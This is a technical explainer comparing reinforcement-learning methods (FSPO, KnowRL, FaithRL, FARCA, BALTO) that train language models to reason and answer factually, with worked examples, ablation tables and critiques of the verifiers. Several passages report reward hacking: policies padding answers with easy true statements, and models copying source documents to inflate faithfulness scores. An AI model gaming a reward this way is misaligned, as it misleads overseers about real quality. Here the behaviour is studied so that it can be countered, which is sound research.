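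Failing answers with 30 claims each would usually have different averages. An answer with 28 true claims and two false ones averages 0.87, and one with 25 true claims averages 0.67, so the better answer gets the higher advantage even though both fail. This difference comes from the extra term in the reward, before FSPO reverses the sign of any advantage.

### FSPO's results

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require combining facts and about 8,000 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they used ordinary reinforcement learning without factual checks. As the verifier, they used HHEM-2.1, a model that scores how well a text supports a claim. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training. For TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, the score is the share of answers that a judge model considers truthful.

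| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large, but they can't all be attributed to the sentence checks, because the baselines are the models before any of this training. HaluEval-QA offers two candidate answers, so guessing should score about 50%. All three models started below that, so part of their improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form.

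A closer test compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Base: with the answer reward alone, with sentence scores added to the reward, and with the full FSPO rule. FSPO did best on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, which suggests that reversing the sign of the advantage helped beyond adding sentence scores to the reward. Training on more factual questions improved accuracy on HaluEval-QA up to 2,000 questions, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results.

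### True sentences that add nothing

FSPO averages the sentence scores in its reward, so a model can't keep raising the reward by writing more true sentences, as it could with the factuality reward of Fine-Grained RLHF. However, the sign rule brings back the incentive to write easy true sentences. With an advantage of size 1, a statement that is almost certain to be true gets nearly +1 on average, whether the answer passes or fails. Words that state no fact get the answer's own advantage, which averages about zero.

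Nie and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. A verifier that checks sentences for false content doesn't measure whether they contribute to the reasoning, so the model learns to write steps that are correct but add no new information.

The remedy compares each sentence with all earlier ones, using an embedding model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. If the verifier accepts a sentence but its similarity to the closest earlier sentence is above 0.9, the method treats it as redundant. The first sentence to repeat a given earlier sentence loses 0.2 of its reward of 1, the second loses 0.4, and the fifth gets no reward. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words. The method then subtracts the average token reward over all answers to the prompt, so a sentence that gets no reward can still have a negative advantage.

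This catches repetition but not every empty sentence. An obvious fact that the model hasn't stated before still earns the full reward. Two useful sentences, one about the bridge's length and one about its width, might also be similar enough to count as repetition.

Nie and colleagues also reward true reasoning steps only when the final answer is right. If it is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1, which removes FSPO's incentive to fill wrong answers with easy true statements. This rule would also penalise all four claims in the failed bridge answer.

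Resampling recovers some of the lost detail. When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, the method keeps the text before it and has the policy write a new continuation. Suppose the method cuts the bridge answer before the false year, and the new continuation passes the verifier. The claims about the designer and the river now appear in both answers, one with a reward of −1 and the other with +1, so their average reward is 0. The false year gets −1 and the new, correct year gets +1. This resembles VinePPO with a single completion, except that the policy also trains on the completion.

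The next table shows how the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B change when each part is removed. The scores are averages over five sets of questions with source texts, and accuracy measures overlap with reference answers.

| Training | Faithful answers, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| Full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
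| Without the repeated-words penalty | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 |

Removing the redundancy penalty had the smallest effect, not much larger than the variation between runs, so these scores give only modest evidence that redundant sentences were doing much harm. Resampling mattered most, and without it the answers were barely more faithful than before training.

### KnowRL and FaithRL

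Unlike FSPO, other methods that check reasoning never reverse the sign of an advantage. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning into facts and adds the share of supported facts to a single reward for the whole answer. That reward also includes +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer, plus +1 or −1 for format. In the bridge example, the share would be 0.75, but GRPO would still give all 60 tokens the same advantage.

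KnowRL's ablation shows no clear benefit from the factual reward. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding it to the other rewards lowered wrong answers on SimpleQA from 60.7% to 57.7% but raised them on the Chinese version from 41.0% to 58.3%. Each test used 300 questions, so the improvement on SimpleQA is nine answers. The untrained model gave wrong answers to 78.0% of the SimpleQA questions, and most of the drop from that level came from refusals. KnowRL doubled the refusal rate to 40.7%, while accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

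*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales the advantage by reasoning step. (Nie and colleagues also call their method FaithRL, but below the name refers only to Gui and Li's.) If an answer's advantage is positive, supported steps get all of it and unsupported steps get a fraction α of it. If the advantage is negative, unsupported steps get all of it and supported steps get the fraction α. Setting α to 0 worked best. With that setting, the true claims in the failed bridge answer would get 0 and the false year would get −1.

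FaithRL also counts a step as supported only if everything it uses belongs to the minimum evidence needed for the answer, so a true but irrelevant fact gets no credit. This limits padding, but it requires questions with annotated evidence, and a request for a few lines about a bridge has no such minimum set.

The reward for the final answer depends on the model's rates of right and false answers before training. A right answer adds the original rate of false answers, a false answer subtracts the original rate of right ones, and a needless refusal gets 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 59.2% right and 16.3% false on the training task, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 78%. A Reinforced Hesitation penalty of about 3.6 gives the same threshold.

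Gui and colleagues tested the reward and the step weights separately on that model. The table shows averages over three sets of questions. Some of the questions can't be answered from the supplied documents.

| Training | Right answers, % | False answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with step weights | 77.8 | 12.0 |
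| FaithRL, both changes | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Most of the reduction in false answers came from the new reward. Adding step weights to it lowered false answers by another 1.5 points and restored 2.6 points of accuracy. The weights had a much clearer effect on the reasoning. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training with the full method and hardly changed with GRPO. The full method took 13.7% more GPU time than GRPO.

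### Tracing facts to their tokens

A sentence or reasoning step can contain both true and false claims. If the model writes that the bridge "opened in 1913 and is 500 metres long", FSPO has to treat the whole sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. FARCA, from Xie and colleagues, separates the two claims.

The program first discards sentences with nothing to verify. GPT-4o then splits each remaining sentence into facts and rewrites each fact so that it makes sense by itself. It is also instructed to return the shortest distinctive span of exact words that expressed the fact in the original sentence. In an example sentence that calls Marie Curie a famous chemist, physicist and writer, the span for the first fact is everything through "chemist", and the span for the second is only "physicist".

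Rules then correct common errors. If a name appears twice in a sentence, the program searches from left to right so that a later fact doesn't match the earlier mention. If GPT-4o has replaced a pronoun with a name, the program matches the fact to the pronoun. It drops any fact whose words it can't find. In training, it matched about 98.3% of facts to a span.

A match shows that the quoted words occur in the text, but not that GPT-4o chose the right ones, and the span often includes more than the error. The prompt's example marks the entire clause for a false statement about a capital city. The claim about the bridge's opening would likewise form one span of 15 tokens. FARCA therefore improves on FSPO mainly when a sentence contains several facts.

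### The score and its reliability

HHEM-2.1-Open gives each fact a support score h between 0 and 1. FARCA converts it to r = 2h − 1, which ranges from −1 for a fact the evidence contradicts to +1 for a fully supported one.

FARCA then estimates how far to trust this judgement. It finds the evidence sentence most similar to the fact, removes it, and runs the verifier again to get a new score r′. If the judgement really depended on that sentence, the score should change. The size of the change determines a reliability weight:

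$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|r - r'| - \mu}{\tau}\right)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set μ to 0.16, the median change on a sample of the training data, and τ to 0.2. A change of 0.44 gives a weight of about 0.8, and a change of 0.08 gives about 0.4. Even a fact whose score doesn't change gets a weight of 0.31.

To support this measure, Xie and colleagues compared three verifiers with human labels on reasoning from 100 questions. All three were more accurate on facts whose scores changed more when the key evidence was missing. Nie and colleagues did find errors when they tested HHEM-2.1 on 200 labelled responses, where it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%.

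However, the test can make a correct judgement look unreliable when the evidence is repeated. If a page states twice that the bridge opened in 1931, removing one of the sentences may barely change the score. False claims may pose a more general problem. The verifier should give "1913" a low support score when the page includes the correct year. Without that sentence, nothing supports 1913 either, so the score may stay low and the weight will be small. A true claim, by contrast, loses its support when the sentence is removed. FARCA could therefore be better at protecting true claims than at penalising false ones, though the researchers report that it corrected both at similar strength in training.

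### Blending the two advantages

FARCA uses the scores twice. The average of w × r over all facts enters the reward for the whole answer, along with +1 or −1 for the final answer and the same for format. GRPO turns this reward into A, and FARCA then computes a separate advantage for each fact:

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

The first part is the shared signal, and the second depends on the result of the fact check. If two facts cover the same token, the token gets the average of their values. Tokens outside every fact keep A.

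The next table shows each method applied to the failed bridge answer, assuming A is −1 in every case. For FARCA, r is 0.9 for a true claim and −0.9 for the false year.

| Method | True claims | False year |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO and KnowRL | −1 | −1 |
| FSPO | +1 | −1 |
| FaithRL, α = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| FARCA, w = 0.8 | +0.52 | −0.92 |
| FARCA, w = 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.96 |

With a weight of 0.8, a true claim gets −0.2 from the shared signal and +0.72 from the check, so training makes it more likely despite the bad verdict. With a weight of 0.4, it gets −0.6 and +0.36, which still leaves a small penalty. The false year gets nearly the full penalty in both cases. A connecting word outside every fact would get −1, a slightly larger penalty than the false year's, although such penalties average out over passing and failing answers.

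The blend also limits the damage from verifier errors. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives a score of −0.9 to the claim naming the true designer, in an answer with an advantage of +1. FSPO would give the claim −1. FARCA, with a weight of 0.4 on the verifier's score, would give it +0.24.

A sign can reverse only if the magnitude of r exceeds (1 − w)/w, which requires a weight w above 0.5 and hence a score change above 0.16. Only 36.3% of facts reached that level in training, and 10.7% of fact spans changed sign. Most of the others kept the sign GRPO had given them, so in practice FARCA corrects the shared signal fairly conservatively.

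### FARCA against the other methods

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,523 mathematics problems, with six answers per prompt. As in FSPO, they used ordinary GRPO for the mathematics problems. Each average below covers SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA.

| Training | Qwen, factual average | Llama, factual average | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 |
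|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.94 | 13.45 | 32.2 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 23.21 | 18.03 | 53.2 | 41.2 |
| KnowRL | 22.66 | 17.95 | 51.8 | 41.0 |
| FSPO | 20.04 | 16.18 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| FaithRL | 23.61 | 18.36 | 53.8 | 41.8 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 20.57 | 63.2 | 47.8 |

FARCA had the highest score on all four factual tests with both models. It beat GRPO by 2.2 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama, and beat FaithRL by slightly less. These gains are modest, and the scores were low to begin with. On SimpleQA, Qwen's F1 score, which combines accuracy on attempted questions with the share of all questions answered correctly, rose from 2.52 with GRPO to 3.56 with FARCA.

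The ablations on Qwen show more directly how much localising the signal helps. Keeping all the scores but averaging them over each sentence lowered the factual average from 25.36 to 24.40. Token tracing therefore added about one point, a little under half of FARCA's lead over GRPO. Setting every reliability weight to 1 lowered the average to 24.43, and replacing r with +1, 0 or −1 lowered it to 24.89. The researchers don't report repeated runs, but changing τ to 0.1 or 0.3 moved the average by no more than 0.11, which suggests a one-point difference is more than noise.

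With Qwen, FARCA beat GRPO by 10 points on MATH-500, a much larger lead than on the factual tests, even though both methods used the same ordinary training for mathematics. Better factual reasoning might carry over to mathematics, but the gap could also come from an unreported difference between the runs, which would affect the factual scores too. The AIME results add little evidence, since each year's competition has only 30 problems. Qwen solved three of the 2025 problems and two of the 2026 problems with FARCA, and one from each year with GRPO.

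It is just as puzzling that FSPO scored below GRPO on all four factual tests with Qwen and on three of four with Llama. Xie and colleagues attribute this to coarse credit, but their ablations suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Unlike FARCA, FSPO assigns credit by sentence, treats the verifier as fully reliable and uses three fixed scores. If the losses from those three changes added up, the average would be about 23.0, well above FSPO's 20.04. FSPO also gained only four points on MATH-500 with Qwen, while GRPO gained 21, so the run may have had a more general problem.

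Other groups have compared FSPO with GRPO as well, with mixed results.

| Study and model | Measure | GRPO, % | FSPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| | False answers | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| Gui and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers | 80.7 | 73.0 |
| | False answers | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful answers | 80.0 | 81.7 |
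| Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful answers | 81.8 | 90.2 |

All of these comparisons come from developers of rival methods, who have less reason to tune FSPO carefully. Still, FSPO did not consistently beat GRPO in them, so it is hard to credit the large gains in Li and Ng's paper to the sign rule alone.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o both to extract the facts for training and to judge the answers in their tests, and they report no human check of the final scores. FARCA also requires running GPT-4o on every sentence with something to verify, and running the verifier twice on every fact.

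The policy could also still learn to pad its answers with easy facts. With an advantage of size 1, a supported fact with r = 0.9 and w = 0.8 gets about +0.72 on average, whether or not it helps to answer the question, while text that states no fact averages zero. The share of reasoning tokens inside traced facts rose steadily early in FARCA's training. Xie and colleagues present this as wider factual supervision, but the share would also rise if the policy had learned to state easy facts.

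## BALTO, a penalty on the false words only

FARCA would still penalise all 15 tokens of the claim about the bridge's opening, although only the year is wrong. *BALTO* narrows the penalty to the year. In a pilot study, its developers found that hallucinated words made up only 2.77% of an answer's tokens on average, yet 94.7% of rollout groups contained at least one answer with a hallucination. A penalty shared by all of an answer's tokens would therefore be frequent and fall mostly on correct text.

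The models in these experiments answer from documents supplied with the question, so a claim counts as false if the documents contradict it or don't contain it. BALTO had the highest share of answers without false claims on every task among the training methods its developers compared, but they measured that share with the same verifier they used in training.

### Finding the false words

The verifier is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger language model. BALTO prompts it once to list the claims in an answer, compare each with the documents, and copy out the shortest wrong piece of text from each false claim. A program finds that text in the answer, allowing for differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation, and marks the tokens that overlap it. If the verifier can't reliably isolate the wrong words, BALTO marks the whole claim.

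Asking the verifier to identify the false words adds very little time, because it must already identify what is wrong with a claim before rejecting it. In a timing test on 15 samples, this took 3.0% longer than checking the claims alone, which would add about 1% to the time for a training step.

BALTO then sets the advantages directly. If N⁻ is the number of marked tokens and N⁺ is the number of tokens in true claims, the advantage of token t is

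$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it is marked as false} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a true claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the bridge answer, the wrong text is "1913", which is two tokens, "19" and "13". The three true claims contain 45 tokens, so each of those tokens gets 2/45, or about 0.044. The table compares this with GRPO, again assuming an advantage of −1 for the failed answer, and with a version of BALTO that penalises the whole false claim.

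| Tokens | GRPO | BALTO | BALTO, whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "19" and "13" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Other 13 tokens of the false claim | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 45 tokens of the true claims | −1 | +0.044 | +0.33 |
| Sum over the answer | −60 | 0 | 0 |

Even the shortest wrong span can include a correct token, such as the "19" here. The extra penalty does little harm if the policy was almost certain of "19", because the gradient for a near-certain token is close to zero.

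### Why the advantages cancel

The penalties add up to −N⁻ and the credits add up to N⁺ × N⁻/N⁺, which is N⁻, so together they sum to zero whenever the answer contains both kinds of token. This limits the gain from padding. Adding another true sentence of 15 tokens to the bridge answer would lower the credit per token from 0.044 to 0.033 and leave the total credit at 2. Under FSPO, all 15 tokens would get the full positive advantage. BALTO still leaves some incentive to pad, because a token in a true claim never gets a penalty and sometimes gets a small credit.

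If an answer has no false claims, N⁻ is 0 and so is every advantage. BALTO therefore learns only from answers with errors. It also doesn't compare an answer with the rest of its group, so it can learn from eight failed answers to the same prompt, where GRPO with a binary verdict would learn nothing.

This rule gives the right year almost no direct credit. When the policy writes 1931, the rest of the answer is also true 81% of the time, and the advantage is then 0. The right year becomes more likely mainly because lowering the probability of "13" raises the probabilities of the other possible tokens in proportion to their current values. If the supplied page gives the year, "31" is probably the most likely alternative and gains the most. A model with no page and no knowledge of the bridge would mostly shift towards other wrong years.

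The words that introduce the year get 0, so BALTO doesn't discourage the policy from mentioning when the bridge opened. This makes sense when the page contains the date and the model only has to report it correctly. Without a page, it may be better to leave the year out. A penalty on the whole claim would encourage that, but a penalty on two tokens would not. BALTO's developers suggest retrieving evidence to check answers written without documents, but they haven't tested this.

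### What the theorems prove

BALTO's first theorem concerns the noise that a shared advantage adds to training. It treats an update as the sum of the token gradients, each multiplied by its advantage. The gradients can be correlated, under some assumptions about how. BALTO's advantages have absolute values that add up to 2N⁻, so the variance of its update is at most 4E[(N⁻)²] times the variance of one token's gradient. GRPO's variance is at least T times that of one token, where T is the length of the answer. BALTO must therefore have the lower variance if

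$$4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$$

An answer with two false tokens out of 60 meets this condition easily, since 4 × 2² is 16. But longer answers usually contain more false tokens, and the left side grows with the square of their number. At the pilot's average of 2.77%, the condition becomes

$$T < \frac{1}{4 \times 0.0277^2} \approx 326$$

For answers longer than about 326 tokens, the theorem doesn't establish which method has the lower variance. This length limit is lower if the number of false tokens varies between answers, because the average of the squares then exceeds the square of the average. BALTO could still have the lower variance in longer answers, since the bound allows for the worst case, in which the gradients are perfectly correlated.

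Lower variance alone doesn't mean better learning. Multiplying every advantage by 0.1 would cut the variance by a factor of 100 without making the signal any clearer. In the failed bridge answer, the absolute advantages add up to 4 under BALTO and 60 under GRPO, so BALTO's updates should be smaller even if its signal is no clearer. On RAGTruth, the average gradient size was 0.020 with BALTO and between 0.145 and 0.214 with the methods that score whole answers. The developers present this difference as support for the theorem, but gradient size doesn't separate noise from signal. They acknowledge that the theorem leaves out clipping, division by length, and the variation between answers with different labels.

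The second theorem covers the extremes of training, where the chance p of a faithful answer is close to 0 or 1. As p approaches 0, GRPO's average update with a binary verdict also approaches 0, while BALTO still has errors to correct. As p approaches 1, GRPO's penalty for a rare failure grows without limit. In practice, the group size caps this penalty, which is −2.65 for one failure in a group of eight answers.

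The theorem also states that BALTO's advantages always stay between −1 and 1, but this holds only if the false tokens don't outnumber the tokens in true claims. With 30 false tokens and 10 tokens in true claims, the formula would give each of the 10 an advantage of +3.

### Results on supplied documents

The BALTO experiments trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three tasks. In ConFiQA, the documents contain altered facts, so a faithful answer has to follow the documents even when they contradict the model's memory. RAGTruth covers several kinds of writing from source material, including summaries. FinLLM-Eval has financial questions whose answers contain many numbers.

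They compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO, one using a binary verdict and the other using the share of claims that the documents support. They also wrote their own version of FSPO, which uses that share as its reward and works on claims instead of sentences.

In the next table, an answer is faithful if the verifier finds no false claims in it. Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same prompt. The Q-Score is the share of faithful answers multiplied by informativeness.

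| Model and training | ConFiQA, faithful % | ConFiQA, Q-Score | RAGTruth, faithful % | RAGTruth, Q-Score | FinLLM-Eval, faithful % | FinLLM-Eval, Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 68.2 | 68.2 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO, binary | 92.8 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 49.9 | 90.2 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, share of claims | 94.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 67.9 | 91.7 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 94.8 | 92.2 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 48.7 |
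| BALTO | 97.5 | 93.8 | 98.4 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 53.6 |
| 4B, untrained | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| GRPO, binary | 97.8 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 19.1 | 82.0 | 19.1 |
| GRPO, share of claims | 88.0 | 81.7 | 93.1 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 34.1 |
| FSPO | 95.8 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 33.2 |
| BALTO | 99.0 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 53.3 | 88.7 | 37.3 |

BALTO has the highest share of faithful answers and the highest Q-Score of the trained models in every column. But its lead over GRPO is often small compared with either method's gain over the untrained model. With the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval, GRPO's shared signal raised faithful answers from 34.6% to 91.7%, and BALTO reached 92.5%. The percentages for this task in the main comparison all match whole numbers of answers out of 133, so the test set was probably that size, and a lead of 0.8 points would be a single answer. The 6.4-point lead on RAGTruth is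 more substantial.

The ranking was similar with Llama-3.1-8B. On RAGTruth, 96.7% of answers were faithful with BALTO, compared with 91.3% with the better version of GRPO. On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO's Q-Score of 48.4 was about one point higher than those of FSPO and GRPO.

### Measures that don't use the training verifier

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B supplied the training signal and also extracted and judged the claims for both measures in the table. All the reinforcement learning methods trained with this verifier, so comparing them is reasonably fair, but BALTO receives more detailed feedback from it and may fit its judging patterns more closely. The verifier scored the trained 8B model as more faithful on RAGTruth than Claude Opus 4.8, at 98.4% to 96.3%, and some of that lead may come from training against the same judge.

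As a separate check, *BALTO* uses DeepSeek-v3.2 to choose between two answers at a time on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. BALTO's answers won 11 of 12 comparisons with GRPO and FSPO. In the other, with the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval, GRPO trained on the share of true claims won 57.7% of the time. The paper doesn't report comparisons with the untrained models, which would show whether the training makes answers worse for readers.

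On ConFiQA, they also matched the answers against reference text. The accuracy score is 50 when answers match the altered document and the original fact equally often. With the 8B model, BALTO raised the score from 70.6 to 80.2, well above the best baseline's 74.4. The 4B model's score rose only from 36.8 to 38.6, so its answers matched the original fact 22.8 points more often than the document. Yet the verifier rated 99.0% of them faithful to the document. Some answers may mention the original fact without asserting it, but a gap this large suggests that the verifier missed answers given from memory.

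All these results come from the method's developers. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five other factuality methods, they did not fully reproduce the published results of any of them, although some of their runs were much shorter than the originals.

### Marking less, and crediting the rest

The ablations on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-8B test the choice of tokens and the size of the credit separately.

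| Setting | Faithful, % | Informative, % | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| No credit for true claims | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Half the usual credit | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the usual credit | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed credit of 0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed credit of 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |

Extending the penalty to the whole claim lowered the Q-Score by 15 points. The answers became less informative because the larger penalty also discouraged the words leading up to the error, and the model could avoid the penalty by making fewer claims. More of the remaining answers also contained errors, for reasons that are less clear. The larger penalty may have disturbed phrases that also appear in true claims.

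Removing the credit for true claims did even more damage, and informativeness fell to 36.1%. A penalty alone makes the false words less likely but doesn't reward the model for keeping the accurate text around them.

A fixed credit, modelled on RLFH, has the opposite problem because it rewards writing more claims even if some are false. In the bridge answer, a credit of 0.3 on each of 45 tokens would add up to 13.5, against a penalty of 2 for the false year. With this setting, only 40.6% of answers were faithful, not much better than the untrained model's 34.6%.

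The need for a balance is more certain than what the exact balance should be. Doubling the credit lowered the Q-Score by 4.8 points, but a difference of that size could be chance, because there were only about 133 test prompts and one figure per setting.

### Wrong labels

A method that penalises individual words depends on marking the right ones. To test this, BALTO's developers corrupted the labels. When they dropped 20% of the labels on false tokens, the Q-Score fell from 53.6 to 48.7. When they relabelled 20% of the tokens in true claims as false, the score fell to 33.2.

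They conclude that penalising true tokens does more harm than missing false ones. This holds when the same percentage of each kind is changed, but the two tests changed very different numbers of tokens. In the bridge answer, the test that misses false tokens would remove the penalty from an average of 0.4 tokens. The test that penalises true tokens would penalise nine of them alongside the two false ones, so most of the penalties would be mistakes.

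The real verifier makes fewer mistakes than that. Human annotators checked it on 90 samples, 30 from each task. It extracted 88.8% of the claims, and 98.4% of those it extracted were valid. It caught 92.4% of the false claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it labeled false were false. Within correctly identified false claims, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong, and it marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens.

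Nearly one in five rejected claims was therefore true. That share would grow as the model improved, because false claims would become rarer while the verifier kept misjudging true ones at the same rate. If 5% of the claims in the human check were false, the verifier wrongly rejected about 1.1% of the true ones. At that rate, about 70% of its rejections would be mistakes once only 0.5% of claims were false. BALTO is especially vulnerable to these mistakes because it ignores answers without rejected claims. The random errors in the corruption test would also partly average out over training, whereas a real verifier may reject the same true statement every time.

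An outside test suggests that locating false text is harder than the human check implies. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark hallucinated spans in RAGTruth answers and compared them with other models. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall over the characters that human annotators had marked. GPT-5 scored 42.9, o3 scored 51.8, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model of similar size to BALTO's verifier, scored 44.8. Their own 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.3. It did much better at detecting whether an answer contained any hallucination, scoring 84.8.

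Multiplying the results of BALTO's human check gives a rough F1 of 75 to 80 for its verifier. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels in RAGTruth. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that re-annotating 408 examples raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a model would have lost precision for finding errors that the first annotators had missed. GPT-5's recall of 71.1% and precision of only 30.7% fit this explanation. Neither set of figures establishes how many of BALTO's penalties fell on the right words.

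### Lost information

The 4B model trained with BALTO had a lower Q-Score than the untrained model on two of the three tasks, scoring 53.3 compared with 62.2 on RAGTruth and 37.3 compared with 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval. More of its answers were faithful, but only 56.7% and 42.1% of them had as many claims as the untrained model's. Every other trained 4B model also scored below the untrained one on both tasks.

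The Q-Score is a harsh test of this loss because the claims it counts include false ones. Suppose a model repeated the untrained model's answers on RAGTruth with the false claims deleted. All its answers would be faithful, but only the 62.2% with nothing to delete would count as informative. Its Q-Score would be 62.2, the same as before, even though readers would lose only false statements.

The untrained model also has an informativeness of 100% by definition, because the measure compares it with itself. If it answered each prompt again with some randomness, the second answer could have fewer claims than the first up to half the time. BALTO's answers had fewer claims on 43.3% of RAGTruth prompts, which chance alone could produce. The figure for FinLLM-Eval was 57.9%, which is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects a real loss of content.

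When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded detail more heavily, they found that the number of claims is a weak measure of how informative an answer is. BALTO's results were more encouraging on MT-RAG, a set of conversations with reference answers. The share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer rose from 44.7% to 47.4% with BALTO and fell slightly with GRPO.

A developer could also add a reward for keeping content. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first tried asking a judge which answer was more informative, ignoring accuracy, but this failed to bring back the missing claims. Rewarding the ratio of claims in the response to claims in the baseline's answer did make responses longer.

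### Copying from the documents

A model can also make its answers more faithful by copying the documents instead of explaining them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. On one set of questions, the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact matches with the reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, even though the reward rose almost to its maximum.

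Models trained with a separate score for each sentence still copied more than the untrained models in every setting. BALTO's rule could also encourage copying, since copied claims can earn credit and are less likely to contain a marked error than claims the model puts in its own words. BALTO's developers don't report how much their models copied.

Pham and colleagues give credit to a sentence only if less than half of it is copied, the documents support it, and the checker does not accept it from the question alone. The method compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in the group's answers, and every token in the sentence gets the resulting advantage. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

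They also tested where the signal should be placed by keeping the same credits but giving the whole answer one advantage. The average error rate of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences was then 4.0% instead of 2.9%. This supports local credit in long answers, but for whole sentences rather than the false words alone. The method penalises all 15 tokens of a sentence with a wrong year and still leads models to write more supported content, so BALTO's loss of information when it penalised whole claims may have depended on the rest of its reward rule.
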